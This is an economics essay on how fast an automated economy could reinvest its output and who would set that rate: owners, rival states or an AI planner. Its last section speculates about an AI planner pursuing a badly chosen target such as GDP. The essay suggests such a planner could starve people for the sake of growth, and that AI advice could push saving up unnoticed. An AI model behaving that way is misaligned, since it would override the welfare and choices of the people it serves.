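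Growth could also be faster than 0.95 a year. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates a rate of 1 to 2 a year if industries can change their methods, using only technology that exists now or did in the past. At that rate, the economy would double every four to eight months.

Some of the gain comes from getting rid of things that only human workers need, such as offices, and some comes from going back to old methods. With free labour, the US economy of 1947 could have reproduced itself more than twice as fast as today's could. Since then, American industry has saved on workers by using more machinery, which takes time to build. If robot labour were cheap, a steel mill with many workers and little equipment could be the better choice.

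Fast growth would also favor cheap capital that wears out sooner. If the economy doubles every year, it will be about a billion times larger by the time a machine built to last 30 years wears out, so the machine's output will hardly matter by then. Replacing shorter-lived capital would raise the gross reinvestment rate.

The savings from cheaper capital are the weakest part of the calculation. Binder based the upper estimates on the AI model Claude's judgement of how far each type of capital could be stripped down, with no measurements to support it.

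### Getting there from today's economy

The Von Neumann rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, and today's economy doesn't. Machinery makes up 1.1% of US output, compared with 17% in Binder's fastest-growing mix. Construction would have to grow from 5% to 20% of output, and basic metals from 0.6% to 7%. Feldman's model describes this problem, in which factories that make consumer goods can't start making machine tools.

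Binder also models the transition, with the US economy simplified to 71 sectors and consumption kept from falling below today's level. In the model, machinery and metals output doubles within months because doubling it takes so little. Energy grows the slowest of the important sectors, because it is already large and power stations take a lot of capital. Everything else needs energy, so Binder uses energy growth to measure the growth of the whole economy.

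This table shows how long energy output takes to grow if factories run day and night and new capital takes half a year to start working:

| Highest share of output invested | Energy output doubles in | Quadruples in |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.3 years | 8.5 years |
| 50% | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 70% or more | 4.1 years | 6.0 years |

Raising the reinvestment limit from 30% to 50% brings the first doubling forward by a year. Going from 50% to 70% gains only about ten more weeks, and going beyond 70% gains nothing. At that point the economy is short of factories that make capital goods, and giving up more haircuts and restaurant meals doesn't create any. Even a planner who cared only about growth would be wrong to demand such sacrifices in the first few years.

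Tearing down existing buildings for their materials would also achieve little. It would speed things up by a few months at most, because people are using most of those buildings, and houses are of little use for making factories.

The limit on useful saving lasts only until the economy has enough machine-makers. After that, the economy can turn nearly all its additional output into capital. If consumption stayed at today's level and new capital worked immediately, the reinvestment rate would pass 60% in the second year and approach 90% in the fourth. A machine economy could therefore use a far higher rate than the Soviet Union or China ever reached, but only after several years of rebuilding.

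In Binder's model, economies that invest 60–80% of output overtake low-saving ones in consumption within a few years and are far ahead by the eighth. Average consumption does not have to fall below today's level in the meantime. The model does not cover how consumption is shared, so some people could still lose even if the total held steady.

The model also has a planner who knows what the economy will need years ahead. Real investors would have to guess, and would compete with everyone else for the same resources. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that a robot could earn twice its cost every year, and expects outsiders to invest in robots until factories can't build them any faster. Binder expects prices of physical goods to rise at first as investors outbid other buyers for machinery and builders. Krugman and Baker describe this happening on a small scale in construction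 today.

The production tables can show how fast an economy would grow at a given reinvestment rate, but not which rate anyone would choose. Binder uses Ramsey's formula as an illustration but doesn't trust any single model of saving. A military race could push the rate up, while attractive new consumer goods or fear of a catastrophe could push it down.

### Why different planners build the same machines

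According to the turnpike theorem in growth theory, planners who care about what the economy can produce at some distant date should first move it to its fastest-growing mix of industries, keep it there for most of the time, and, near the end, switch to producing what they want. The theorem is named after the American word for a toll road, because a driver on a long journey often goes out of the way to reach a motorway, stays on it for most of the trip, and leaves it near the destination.

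Suppose an economy has 100 workshops, and each can make either one house or one more workshop a year. A planner who wants as many houses as possible after ten years should build only workshops for nine years. The economy would then have 51,200 workshops, which could make 51,200 houses in the tenth year. If half the workshops had made houses every year instead, the ten-year total would be about 5,700 houses.

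A planner who wanted tanks would do the same for nine years, assuming the workshops could also make tanks. An observer in the fifth year would see both planners building only workshops, and couldn't tell which of them meant to house people. In a real economy the plans would start to differ somewhat earlier, because tank factories and building firms need different equipment.

The nine years without houses come from caring only about the final total, not from the theorem itself. Planners who also care about people during those years will build some houses throughout, so how much people consume along the way is better evidence of a planner's aims than the machines are. The switch at the end happens only if there is an end date. Planners who keep postponing that date can put off the switch forever, as in the two-sector model.

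### Does growth need human buyers?

Economists argued about how much reinvestment a machine economy could use long before robots existed. Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, an economist in the Russian Empire who had studied industrial crises in England, thought capitalism could keep growing even if consumption fell, as long as industries grew in the right proportions. In 1905 he imagined capitalists replacing every worker but one with machines. The last worker would set all the machines in motion, which would produce new machines and whatever the capitalists wanted to consume.

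The steel-and-machine economy shows that this is arithmetically possible. It makes 200 tonnes of steel a year. Steelmakers buy 100 tonnes for the next round of production, and machine-makers buy the other 100. Every firm sells everything it makes, although no household buys anything.

The Marxist Rosa Luxemburg thought this missed the point. In *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913), she asked who would buy the ever-growing output, and why capitalists would keep building machines just to build more machines. She concluded that capitalism needed customers outside itself, such as peasants and people in the colonies.

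Luxemburg was wrong that the goods must go unsold, because investment is a source of demand. But her question about motives is a good one. The steelmakers and machine-makers buy all 200 tonnes only because they expect to expand. If they decided to make the same amount next year, they would need just 160 tonnes of steel and 80 machines, and a fifth of this year's output would have no buyer. Firms would then cut production, which would reduce their orders further. Kalecki, writing about this debate in 1967, pointed out that capitalists don't invest as a class. Each firm invests if it expects a profit, so growth that is possible for all of them together may still not happen.

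The economist Alex Imas applies the same worry to AI in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* He describes an island with 100 workers and ten owners. The workers catch fish and pick coconuts, and each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day. When machines take over both jobs, the workers have no income, and the owners still want only 200 items. The machines could make 10,000, but nobody has a reason to run them at full capacity or build more.

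Imas also gives a numerical version. Before automation, workers receive 60% of income. They spend 90% of each additional unit of income, while owners spend 20%. Automation then cuts the workers' share to 5%. If nobody invests, output falls from 100 to 52, even though the economy could produce much more. If investment starts at 15% of output, it would have to rise above 50% to keep output at 100. Imas considers that unrealistic unless there are many more profitable projects, and without them output falls to about 37.

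Binder's results suggest that investing 50% of output is physically feasible within a few years, but they don't show that it would be profitable. The six-week payback on a robot assumes that its work is worth $30 an hour, the price of a human worker today. Once robots are common, competition would push that price down towards what a robot costs to run. In an economy growing at the Von Neumann rate, capital could still earn 59% a year, but owners would receive the return as more machines, which are only worth having if someone eventually has a use for them.

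In some models, demand can never fall short. The economy in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), for example, always produces as much as it can, and whatever people don't consume becomes investment. Results from such a model can't show whether human buyers are necessary.

Imas doubts that AI will shrink the economy. Rich people keep finding new things to want, such as air conditioning and foreign travel in the past, and perhaps treatments that extend life in the future. Automation would also probably be gradual, giving governments time to respond. But Imas thinks weak demand could slow growth.

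Automation might instead leave an economy with too little saving. In a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues, which Imas describes, young people save out of their wages for old age. As software replaces them, their wages fall and so do their savings. In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8%, then falls to 4.2% below its starting level, and the capital stock shrinks by 65%. With a much higher saving rate, the same technology leaves people permanently better off. Whether an automated economy invests too much or too little could therefore depend on who receives its income.

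A planner who controlled the whole economy wouldn't need customers. The planner could order the steel mill to supply the machine factory and the machine factory to supply the mill. That could prevent slumps, as Lange hoped, but it would also remove a check, because unsold goods would no longer force anyone to ask what the machines were for.

Private owners could also have reasons to keep building besides selling to consumers. Even owners who are satisfied with what they consume might want weapons, a larger army than a neighbour's, influence over other owners, or some enormous project of their own.

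Human needs could absorb a great deal of output first. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. At the speeds in the transition model, a machine economy could produce that much within about a decade. But in a market, people need money to buy what they need, and most now get it from wages.

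## Who would set the rate if private owners and rival states held the machines?

If nearly all income went to the owners of machines, those owners would together set the reinvestment rate, mostly without meaning to. Even if property rights held and AI systems did what their owners asked, the rate could rise far above what most people, and even most owners, would choose. This is because owners who reinvest more end up with more of the capital, and rivals who fear falling behind reinvest more than they would like.

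### When saving comes only from owners

A country's saving depends partly on who gets its income. Suppose workers earn 60 out of 100 units of output and save 5% of that, while owners get the other 40 and save 40%. The country saves 3 + 16 = 19 units. If machines replace all the workers and owners still save 40% of their income, the country saves 40 out of every 100 units, more than twice as much as before, even though nobody has decided to save more.

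The economist Nicholas Kaldor described this link between saving and the division of income in 1955. In 1962 Luigi Pasinetti took account of the fact that workers who save come to own capital too, and found that the owners' saving rate still ties growth to the return on capital. If owners live entirely off capital and reinvest a share s of their income, their fortunes grow at s times the return. In steady growth the whole economy must grow at the same rate, because otherwise the owners' share of capital would keep changing. So:

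growth rate = owners' saving rate × return on capital

In the economies Kaldor and Pasinetti studied, the number of workers and their productivity determined growth, so the return on capital had to adjust. If such an economy grows by 3% a year and owners reinvest half their income, capital earns 6%. In a machine economy, technology determines the return, and growth depends on how much of their income owners reinvest. At a return of 59%, the economy grows by about 30% a year if owners reinvest half their income and by 53% if they reinvest 90%.

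Each owner's choice affects the national reinvestment rate in proportion to the owner's income, and ownership is very unequal. In 2023, the richest 1% of Americans held 54% of the publicly traded shares that households owned, and the poorer half held 1%, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Suppose all capital were divided the same way, and the richest 1% reinvested 80% of their income while everyone else reinvested 10%. The national rate would be 48%, compared with 11% if everyone's preference counted equally.

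Control can be even more concentrated than ownership. In a June 2026 interview with Trammell and Imas, Patel points out that Mark Zuckerberg could have Meta pay out its profits but prefers to spend them on data centres. Other shareholders who want to consume more can sell their shares, but the company's profits still go into data centres.

Owners could come to set the reinvestment rate before machines do all the work. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) ask when an economy can fund automation without any savings from wages. Their model treats AI workers as "artificial labour", which does a worker's job, but people can own it and build more of it, like a machine. An economy reaches "breakaway" when savings out of income from capital and artificial labour cover the cost of maintaining the machines and automating further.

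In this invented example, owners save 40% of their income and workers 10%:

| | Before more automation | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 98 |
| Wages | 50 | 40 |
| Income from capital and artificial labour | 50 | 58 |
| Owners' savings | 20 | 23.2 |
| Workers' savings | 5 | 4 |
| Investment needed to continue | 22 | 23 |

At first the owners are 2 units short of being able to pay for everything themselves, so they need the workers' savings. Then firms replace people with AI systems that are slightly worse at the job. Output falls, but enough income moves to the owners to cover the shortfall. Edhan and Hellman prove that this can happen in their model, so automation can keep going even while it makes the economy poorer.

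They also find that wages can persist after breakaway, and can even rise in the jobs that remain. Workers could therefore lose their influence over investment while most of them still had jobs. But the result depends on the saving rate for each kind of income staying fixed. If owners responded to automation by consuming more, breakaway would come later or not at all.

### How patient owners take over

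Owners differ in how much they reinvest, and this changes the national rate over time. Suppose capital earns 50% a year. One family owns 1% of it and reinvests 90% of its income, so its fortune grows by 45% a year. All the other owners reinvest 40%, so their fortunes grow by 20%.

| Year | Patient family's share of capital | National reinvestment rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 40.5% |
| 10 | 6% | 43% |
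| 20 | 31% | 55% |
| 30 | 75% | 77% |
| 40 | 95% | 88% |

The overall reinvestment rate more than doubles even though no owner changes the share they reinvest. The other owners' capital grows nearly 1,500-fold in 40 years but ends up as 5% of the total.

High returns make this much faster. In the example, the patient family owns half of all capital after 24 years. With a return of 5% and the same habits, it would need 190 years, which is one reason patient families don't already own all capital.

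*On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (Becker, 1980) works out how Ramsey's thrifty families come to own everything in an economy where returns fall as capital accumulates. People add to their capital only while the return is higher than their discount rate. Suppose three families have discount rates of 2%, 4% and 6%. Once the return drops below 6%, the third family starts to consume its capital, and below 4% the second does too. The first family keeps adding capital until the return reaches 2%, and by then it owns everything.

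Takashi Hayashi notes that if the return never falls, households split into one class whose wealth shrinks towards nothing and another whose wealth grows without limit. With a return of 59%, almost everyone who owns anything would be in the growing class, and less patient owners' wealth would just grow more slowly.

These results assume that discount rates stay the same as people get richer, that families live for ever or treat their heirs' consumption as their own, and that no new families arrive. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin add newcomers who start with nothing and find that less patient people can then keep some of the capital.

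At very high returns, the owners whose capital grows fastest would mainly be those for whom extra wealth hardly loses its appeal, even if they are less patient than others. By the Ramsey rule, an owner's consumption and capital grow at (r − ρ)/η, where r is the return, ρ is the owner's discount rate, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to the owner. At a return of 59%, the capital of an owner with a discount rate of 1% and an η of 2 grows by 29% a year, while that of an owner with a discount rate of 10% and an η of 1 grows by 49%. The values of the fastest-growing owners would eventually determine the reinvestment rate, even if few people shared them.

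Owners also have to avoid going bust. The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed in 1992 that, among investors who save at the same rate, the market favours those who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, a strategy known as the Kelly rule. Suppose an investment has a 60% chance each year of doubling the money and a 40% chance of losing it all. An owner who stakes everything each year has the highest average result but only a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten years. An owner following the Kelly rule would stake a fifth of their wealth each year.

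In later work, Blume and Easley found that markets select for patience and accurate beliefs together, so a patient owner with bad forecasts can lose to a less patient one with good forecasts. This result holds only if people can trade every kind of risk and the economy doesn't grow without limit. If AI advisers gave everyone equally good forecasts, differences in saving and appetite for risk would matter more.

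### "Capital in the 22nd Century" and its critics

Trammell and Patel apply this reasoning to the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past because returns fell and wages rose when the rich built more machines than workers could use. This limited inequality, but robots would remove that limit.

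Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has it all. The highest recorded for a country's incomes is 0.63. They think the coefficient might settle around 0.95 after full automation, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. It would keep rising if the rich saved at a higher rate or earned higher returns, and Trammell and Patel expect both. Some of the best investments are in private companies that small savers can't buy into, and private companies' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

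In the past, heirs often broke up great fortunes by spending them. Suppose heirs waste half of the patient family's fortune every 30 years, which costs it about 2.3% a year. At a return of 5%, the family's wealth would grow about 2.5% a year faster than other owners' before this waste, so the waste cancels nearly all of its advantage. At a return of 50%, the advantage is 21% a year, and the waste hardly matters. Families could also put their money in trusts that heirs can't spend, or the owners could live much longer. Charitable foundations in the United States generally have to pay out 5% of their assets each year, which would barely slow their growth if capital earned 59%.

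In the interview, Imas doubts that many people want to accumulate wealth forever. He says rich industrialists have usually wanted admiration, and built libraries to get it. Patel replies that a few exceptions would be enough, because their capital would outgrow everyone else's. Patel's arithmetic is right if returns stay high.

The returns may not last, however. Albrecht (2026) points out in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that capital can grow without limit only if it always earns more than its yearly loss of value plus the return savers demand for waiting. Fast progress increases that loss by making old equipment obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3%, a new machine has to earn 33% a year, however many machines already exist. If new machines ever earn less, accumulation stops, perhaps with owners getting 70% or 80% of income instead of all of it.

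Binder's estimate of 59% already allows for capital wearing out at recent rates, so for a long time returns could be well above what savers demand. Albrecht's argument is stronger for the distant future, because land or energy would eventually run short.

But the public wouldn't regain control of the rate if returns fell. Becker's result applies to exactly that case, and the most patient owners still end up with the capital. The gross reinvestment rate could also stay very high. In an economy that has stopped accumulating capital, it equals capital's share of income × depreciation ÷ (depreciation + the return savers demand). If capital gets 80% of income, Albrecht's figures of 30% depreciation and a 3% return give 0.8 × 30 ÷ 33, so 73% of output would go to replacing equipment. If the equipment was replaced because it was obsolete, people would at least get better machines each time.

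Returns could also fall even while machines multiply quickly. Trammell notes in the interview that one robot might become 100 robots within a year while the price of robots collapses. Suppose an owner's machines multiply by 1.59 in a year, but each can then be exchanged for 35% less of what the owner wants to consume. Measured in consumption, the return is only about 3%. An owner who wanted concerts or beach houses might stop investing and start spending, but one who wanted machines for their own sake, or to settle other planets, would still see a return of 59%.

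In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions but thinks the assumptions are absurd. Trammell and Patel assume that people, rather than the AI systems that manage the capital, will keep owning it, and that everyone will respect property claims of unlimited size. Mowshowitz quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who finds it odd that such capable AI would still obey people and the property law of 2025. Thompson expects ideas about property to change considerably if abundance arrives.

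Governments have often seized property, and a few families who owned nearly everything would be a tempting target. Fear of seizure would act like a higher discount rate, as the risk of extinction does, so owners would reinvest less. Owners who could protect their property would have less reason to cut reinvestment, so selection might favour people with armies or friends in government.

Mowshowitz also argues that extreme inequality needn't be a disaster, since a very small tax on such great wealth could support everyone else. The tax would work only if someone could still make the owners pay it.

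### Do owners save more as they get richer?

The example of the patient family assumes that people never change their saving habits. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) models owners who become keener to save as they get richer. The return they need to hold on to their wealth is ρ/(1 + θW), which falls as their wealth, W, grows. Here θ is how much they value wealth for its own sake.

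Suppose ρ is 6% and θ is 0.01. Owners with 50 units of wealth want a return of 4%, owners with 100 want 3%, and owners with 200 want 2%. Suppose also that AI capital pays a steady 3% across this range, because AI systems supply the labour that new machines need. Owners with 50 units let their capital shrink, while owners with 200 build more until something else, such as electricity, runs short and pushes the return down. The same economy can therefore settle at a low or high level of capital, with a tipping point at 100.

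Excessive optimism can move the economy from the low level of capital to the high one, while investors who price capital correctly never move it there. If investors overestimate the return on AI, they bid up the price of capital and build more of it. If the economy has passed the tipping point by the time they notice the mistake, prices fall but the high level of capital sustains itself. If they notice before then, the economy returns to the low level.

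In Caballero's model, workers earn higher wages at the high level, although their share of income is smaller. The owners fund the boom by consuming less, and they bear the loss when prices fall. Interest rates rise during the boom and end up lower than they were before it.

Caballero presents the numbers as illustrations, so we can't use the model to judge whether the boom of 2025 and 2026 is near a tipping point. Short-lived capital would make a tipping point harder to pass. If chips lose a quarter of their value each year, 42% of what investors built is left after three years, and owners must want to replace the rest. But the model shows that a country could build a large machine economy because investors made a mistake, and then keep it because the people who got rich were content with low returns.

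Automation can also reduce the capital stock, as in the model by Benzell and colleagues. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) models households that save partly to insure against losing their skilled jobs. In the pessimistic scenario, automation hurts less skilled workers, makes retraining harder and roughly triples the annual depreciation rate of capital, from 6% to about 18%. Concentrated ownership keeps much of the gain from ordinary households. The economy ends up with less capital and less consumption than it would have without automation. In the optimistic scenario, AI raises productivity more, ownership is broader and capital lasts longer, and both capital and consumption rise.

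Bayraktar uses data on AI adoption, share ownership and spending habits to place the United States near the boundary between the two scenarios. This placement is a rough guide at best, because several of the model's most important figures, including the speed of obsolescence, are assumptions.

None of these three models from 2026 includes the selection among owners that worries Trammell and Patel. Caballero's owners are all alike, Edhan and Hellman fix the saving rates, and Bayraktar's households all have the same discount rate. If owners differed in how much they wanted to accumulate, the reinvestment rate in each model would probably rise over time.

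### Rivals who are afraid to consume

Suppose two countries start out the same size, and each could grow at a rate of 0.8 a year if it reinvested everything, close to Binder's estimate for factories that run day and night. The first reinvests everything, while the second consumes half its output and grows at 0.4. After two years the first is 4.95 times its original size and the second 2.23 times, so the first is about 2.2 times as large as the second. It could then put half its output into weapons and still have more left than the second reinvests. After five years the first is more than seven times as large as the second.

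A country has to consume something, but even if the first country used 5% of its output to feed and house people, it would still be twice as large as the second after two years. The same choice mattered far less at past growth rates. If reinvesting more raised a country's growth from 2% to 4% a year, it would need 35 years to become twice as large as its rival.

Whether governments race to reinvest depends on what they want and what they expect of each other. Suppose each government values consuming half its output at 5 points and loses 8 points if it falls behind. If both consume half, each gets 5. If both reinvest everything, each gets 0. A government that consumes half while its rival reinvests everything gets 5 − 8 = −3, so if it expects its rival to reinvest everything, it will do the same.

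If being ahead is worth only 2 points, neither government wants to race as long as it trusts the other to consume. They could still end up racing if each fears that the other will. If being ahead is worth 6, each will race whatever the other does, and both get 0 instead of the 5 they would get if both consumed. Each country's planner could then serve its people faithfully and still reinvest far more than they wanted.

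Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether the leading country in AI could come to dominate the world through growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. The essay sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop it. A commenter on the essay thinks even a small country could outgrow the world if it had a big enough head start and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The last two are big assumptions, because a country that feared being overtaken would have strong reasons to do both.

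A larger economy also doesn't always win. A country with enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack may not need as many factories as its rival. And a government that expects war this year should build weapons rather than a new machine factory, which wouldn't help in time. Rivalry raises reinvestment most when governments expect a long contest that could turn dangerous later.

Firms can get into similar races. Suppose ten firms compete for a market worth 100, and each one's chance of winning it equals its share of their total investment. Each firm then does best by investing 9 if the others do the same, so together they spend 90 to win 100. With two firms, the total is 50. Shareholders who owned a piece of every firm would prefer them all to spend less. Some of the spending may still benefit consumers, because competing firms also cut prices and improve their products. Doing so leaves owners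 with less profit to reinvest.

Trammell points out that rich people might also compete for influence over politics or religion. No amount of wealth is ever enough for that if their rivals keep getting richer.

Governments compete for investors as well. Trammell and Patel note that owners can move capital abroad by building their new machines there. Suppose an owner has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one raises its tax on capital to pay for its citizens' consumption. If the owner puts all new investment in the other country, that country will hold twice as much of the owner's capital as the first after about eight years at a 5% return, but in less than a year at 59%. A government that tried to give its people a larger share could therefore lose much of its economy within a single term of office.

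The AI researcher David Duvenaud fears that this kind of competition would also threaten people's political rights. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he says Western states have treated people well for the last few centuries because the states needed them. If AI did all the work more cheaply, citizens would only cost the state money, and millions of them would have time to demand more. Governments that respected their citizens' rights might then fall behind governments that silenced them.

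This may exaggerate how expensive people would be. In a machine economy that doubles every 14 months, a fixed, generous standard of living would take 10% of output at first and about 0.5% five years later. A government that paid for it would soon be only slightly behind a rival that paid nothing. The pressure would be greatest in the first few years, when the cost was still a large share of output and a small lead could grow quickly.

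Rivalry can also push consumption up. East and West Germany competed partly over living standards, because people could compare the two and, until 1961, leave fairly easily through Berlin. The East German government cared because it was losing doctors, engineers and skilled workers, but a government with machines to do their jobs might have welcomed their departure.

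## How could an AI planner's choice drift from human welfare?

Owners and governments in a race may reinvest more than most people would like, but somebody still wants the machines they build. If AI systems made the investment decisions, the reinvestment rate could be one that nobody wanted. The planner might have a badly chosen target, or be far more patient than the people it serves. It might get no warning when people have too little to consume, or keep postponing their consumption for reasons that sound sensible.

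### A target that counts robots and meals alike

GDP counts everything at market prices, so a $30,000 robot counts for as much as 3,000 meals at $10 each. In the small economy, this year's output is 100 units whether people consume 75 of them or 15, so a planner judged on this year's GDP has no reason to prefer either. But a planner judged on growth has a reason to prefer 15, because output grows by 23% if people consume 15 units and by only 3.3% if they consume 75, as long as the machines can run without workers.

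A deadline doesn't solve the problem. In the workshop example, the planner who wanted houses switched to building them in the tenth year, but a planner who wants the highest GDP that year has no reason to switch if a new workshop sells for as much as a house.

Economists do have a good reason for counting investment. Weitzman (1976), in *On the Welfare Significance of National Product in a Dynamic Economy*, showed that under certain conditions a country's net output, meaning consumption plus the value of net investment, measures how much consumption people can expect over the whole future:

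net output now = discount rate × present value of all consumption from now on

Mukoyama (2021), in *Weitzman (1976)*, gives a short derivation. People hold on to capital only if it earns at least their discount rate; otherwise they would rather consume. If that rate is 5%, each unit of net investment adds 0.05 units to net output in every later year. An economy that produces 100 units and consumes 60 invests the other 40, so its net output grows by 2 units, or 2%. If it keeps dividing its output this way, the present value of all its consumption is 60 ÷ (0.05 − 0.02) = 2,000. Consuming 100 units a year for ever has the same present value, and 100 units is the economy's net output today, so the 40 units invested in new machines are worth as much to people as 40 units of consumption.

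The table compares four plans for this economy. The last column gives the steady yearly consumption that would be worth as much to people as the whole plan.

| Plan | Consumption now | Consumption from year 50 | Net output in year 50 | Worth the same as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consume everything | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Always reinvest 40% | 60 | 163, still growing | 272 | 100 |
| Reinvest everything for 50 years, then consume everything | 0 | 1,218 | 1,218 | 100 |
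| Reinvest everything for ever | 0 | 0 | 1,218 | 0 |

All four plans start with a net output of 100, a figure that is right for the first three but completely wrong for the fourth. The proof assumes that discounted net output shrinks towards zero in the distant future. Under the fourth plan, output grows by 5% a year and is discounted at 5% a year, so its discounted value never shrinks. The accounts also look identical under the third and fourth plans for 50 years.

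The error comes from the price of the machines. In Weitzman's economy, a machine's price reflects the consumption people expect from it. If a planner never intends to turn machines into consumption, those machines are worth nothing to people, but national accounts would still record them at cost or at the price other machine-makers pay.

Weitzman (2000), in *The linearised Hamiltonian as comprehensive NDP*, sets out further conditions. The accounts must cover everything that affects well-being, including clean air and work at home, and every kind of capital, including forests and skills. The economy must also be following the best path for a single representative consumer, so the result doesn't show whether one family gets everything. GDP fails even the simplest condition because it doesn't subtract depreciation, so a planner could raise it by building machines that wear out quickly and replacing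 them.

A more sensible target would be discounted consumption, perhaps with a minimum for everyone, but someone would then have to choose ρ and η. A capable AI system would plausibly understand what people meant by "growth" and not starve them to achieve it, but understanding the purpose of a target may not be enough. Soviet factory managers surely knew that their customers wanted good pumps, not heavy ones, but they made heavy ones because the state rewarded gross output. An AI planner's behaviour would likewise depend on what its training had rewarded as well as on what it understood.

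### How patient are language models?

A planner with a sensible target could still weigh the present against the future differently than the people it serves do. Researchers have looked for such differences mainly by asking language models to choose between less money now and more money later.

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025), in *EconEvals*, asked 16 models to choose on a user's behalf between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. They raised the larger sum in small steps, asked each question 20 times and swapped the order of the options half the time. The yearly interest rate that best fitted each model's choices ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

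Here is what three of the models would do if they used these rates as ρ in the Ramsey formula, in an economy where capital earns 59% a year:

| Model | Implied yearly rate | Reinvestment rate if η = 1 | Reinvestment rate if η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 94% | 47% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 91% | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 81% | 40% |

The choice of model matters much less than η, which this test doesn't measure. Another test in the same study comes a little closer to measuring it. The models assigned tasks to four workers, and paying the workers equally cost the company about 30% of its revenue. On a scale from 0 (equal pay) to 1 (maximum revenue), 15 of the 16 models scored 0.33 or less, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 0.69. A planner that avoided inequality between generations as strongly as most of these models avoided it between workers would have a high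 η and would reinvest less. But the test doesn't show that models would treat generations the way they treat workers, and a few capable models went from one extreme to the other between runs.

Other experiments give different estimates of how patient models are. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard 27-question test of patience. Under the usual formula for that test, a reward loses half its value after 77 days for the average person and after at least 200 days for the language models they tested, which were three to eight times as patient as people. Even a model eight times as patient as people would want about 60% more money to wait a year, whereas the models in *EconEvals* wanted 4% to 11% more. Some of that gap may come from differences in the models, since Rios-Sialer and colleagues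 worked mainly with small ones, and some from differences in the questions.

Their second experiment tested whether models would take a deadline into account. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years for someone who needed results within one to five years. Only the smaller sum would arrive in time, but the small model Qwen3-4B chose the larger one in about half of trials, depending mostly on which option was listed first. Of 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones chose the smaller sum at least 95% of the time. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also finds that most models don't discount consistently when choosing between sooner and later rewards.

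Some changes to a prompt's wording affect a model's patience more than others. Fish and colleagues gave the user 36 different names and found almost no effect. But in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) found that two reasoning models picked later rewards when prompts stressed the future. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step made one small model less patient and a larger one more patient.

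These results are very weak evidence of how an AI system would run an economy. Someone who can save and borrow at 5% should take $106 next year over $100 now, however impatient they are, because they can borrow against the $106 and spend more today. So a model that knows about interest rates may be giving sound financial advice, and its answer needn't reflect any view about how much later well-being counts. The sums were also too small to affect anyone's standard of living, and no choice changed how much the economy could produce later. *EconEvals* tested only models released before December 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

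*AI Financial Advice* (2026) compares a language model's saving advice to households with a standard model of how people should save over their lives. The advice fits the standard model only if people are unrealistically patient. Under this advice, retired people also spend their savings more slowly than in the standard model, and people who lose their jobs cut their consumption sharply even though they could live off their savings.

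Advice like this could raise a country's reinvestment rate without a central planner or anyone else deciding to raise it. If an adviser persuaded households in the small economy to save 15 units instead of 10, investment could rise from 25 units to 30. Each household might think the advice was merely cautious.

The simplest remedy is to tell the system which discount rate to use. When Fish and colleagues gave 15 models an interest rate to follow, the models chose correctly at least 94% of the time. An AI planner's own patience therefore matters most when its principal doesn't specify a rate. But even economists disagree widely about ρ, so principals might find it hard to agree on which rate to specify.

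### Machines don't slow down when people are hungry

Stalin kept workers fed partly because hungry workers produced less. In the effort model, his surplus was largest when workers consumed 60 units and produced 97. Suppose those figures describe 100 workers, and machines gradually take over their jobs. If the machines' upkeep is ignored, a ruler who cares only about the surplus would do this:

| Work done by machines | Workers needed | Their consumption | Output | Surplus |
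|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 60 | 97 | 37 |
| 50% | 50 | 30 | 98.5 | 68.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 6 | 99.7 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The workers who keep their jobs consume as much as before, because underpaying them would still reduce output. But the ruler needs fewer of them, and nothing in the model makes the ruler feed the rest. Most of the protection could therefore disappear long before automation is complete, and average pay among people with jobs wouldn't show it.

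The effort constraint also gave rulers information, because Stalin could tell from a fall in productivity that workers were going short. In a machine economy, output figures would look the same whether people were comfortable or starving. Even a planner who wanted to serve people would have to find out how they were faring some other way, such as by asking them.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to whole societies. They argue that even cruel systems eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs, because they depended on people. States also had reasons to build schools and extend political rights, because they needed taxpayers, soldiers and educated workers. AI could remove those reasons one after another.

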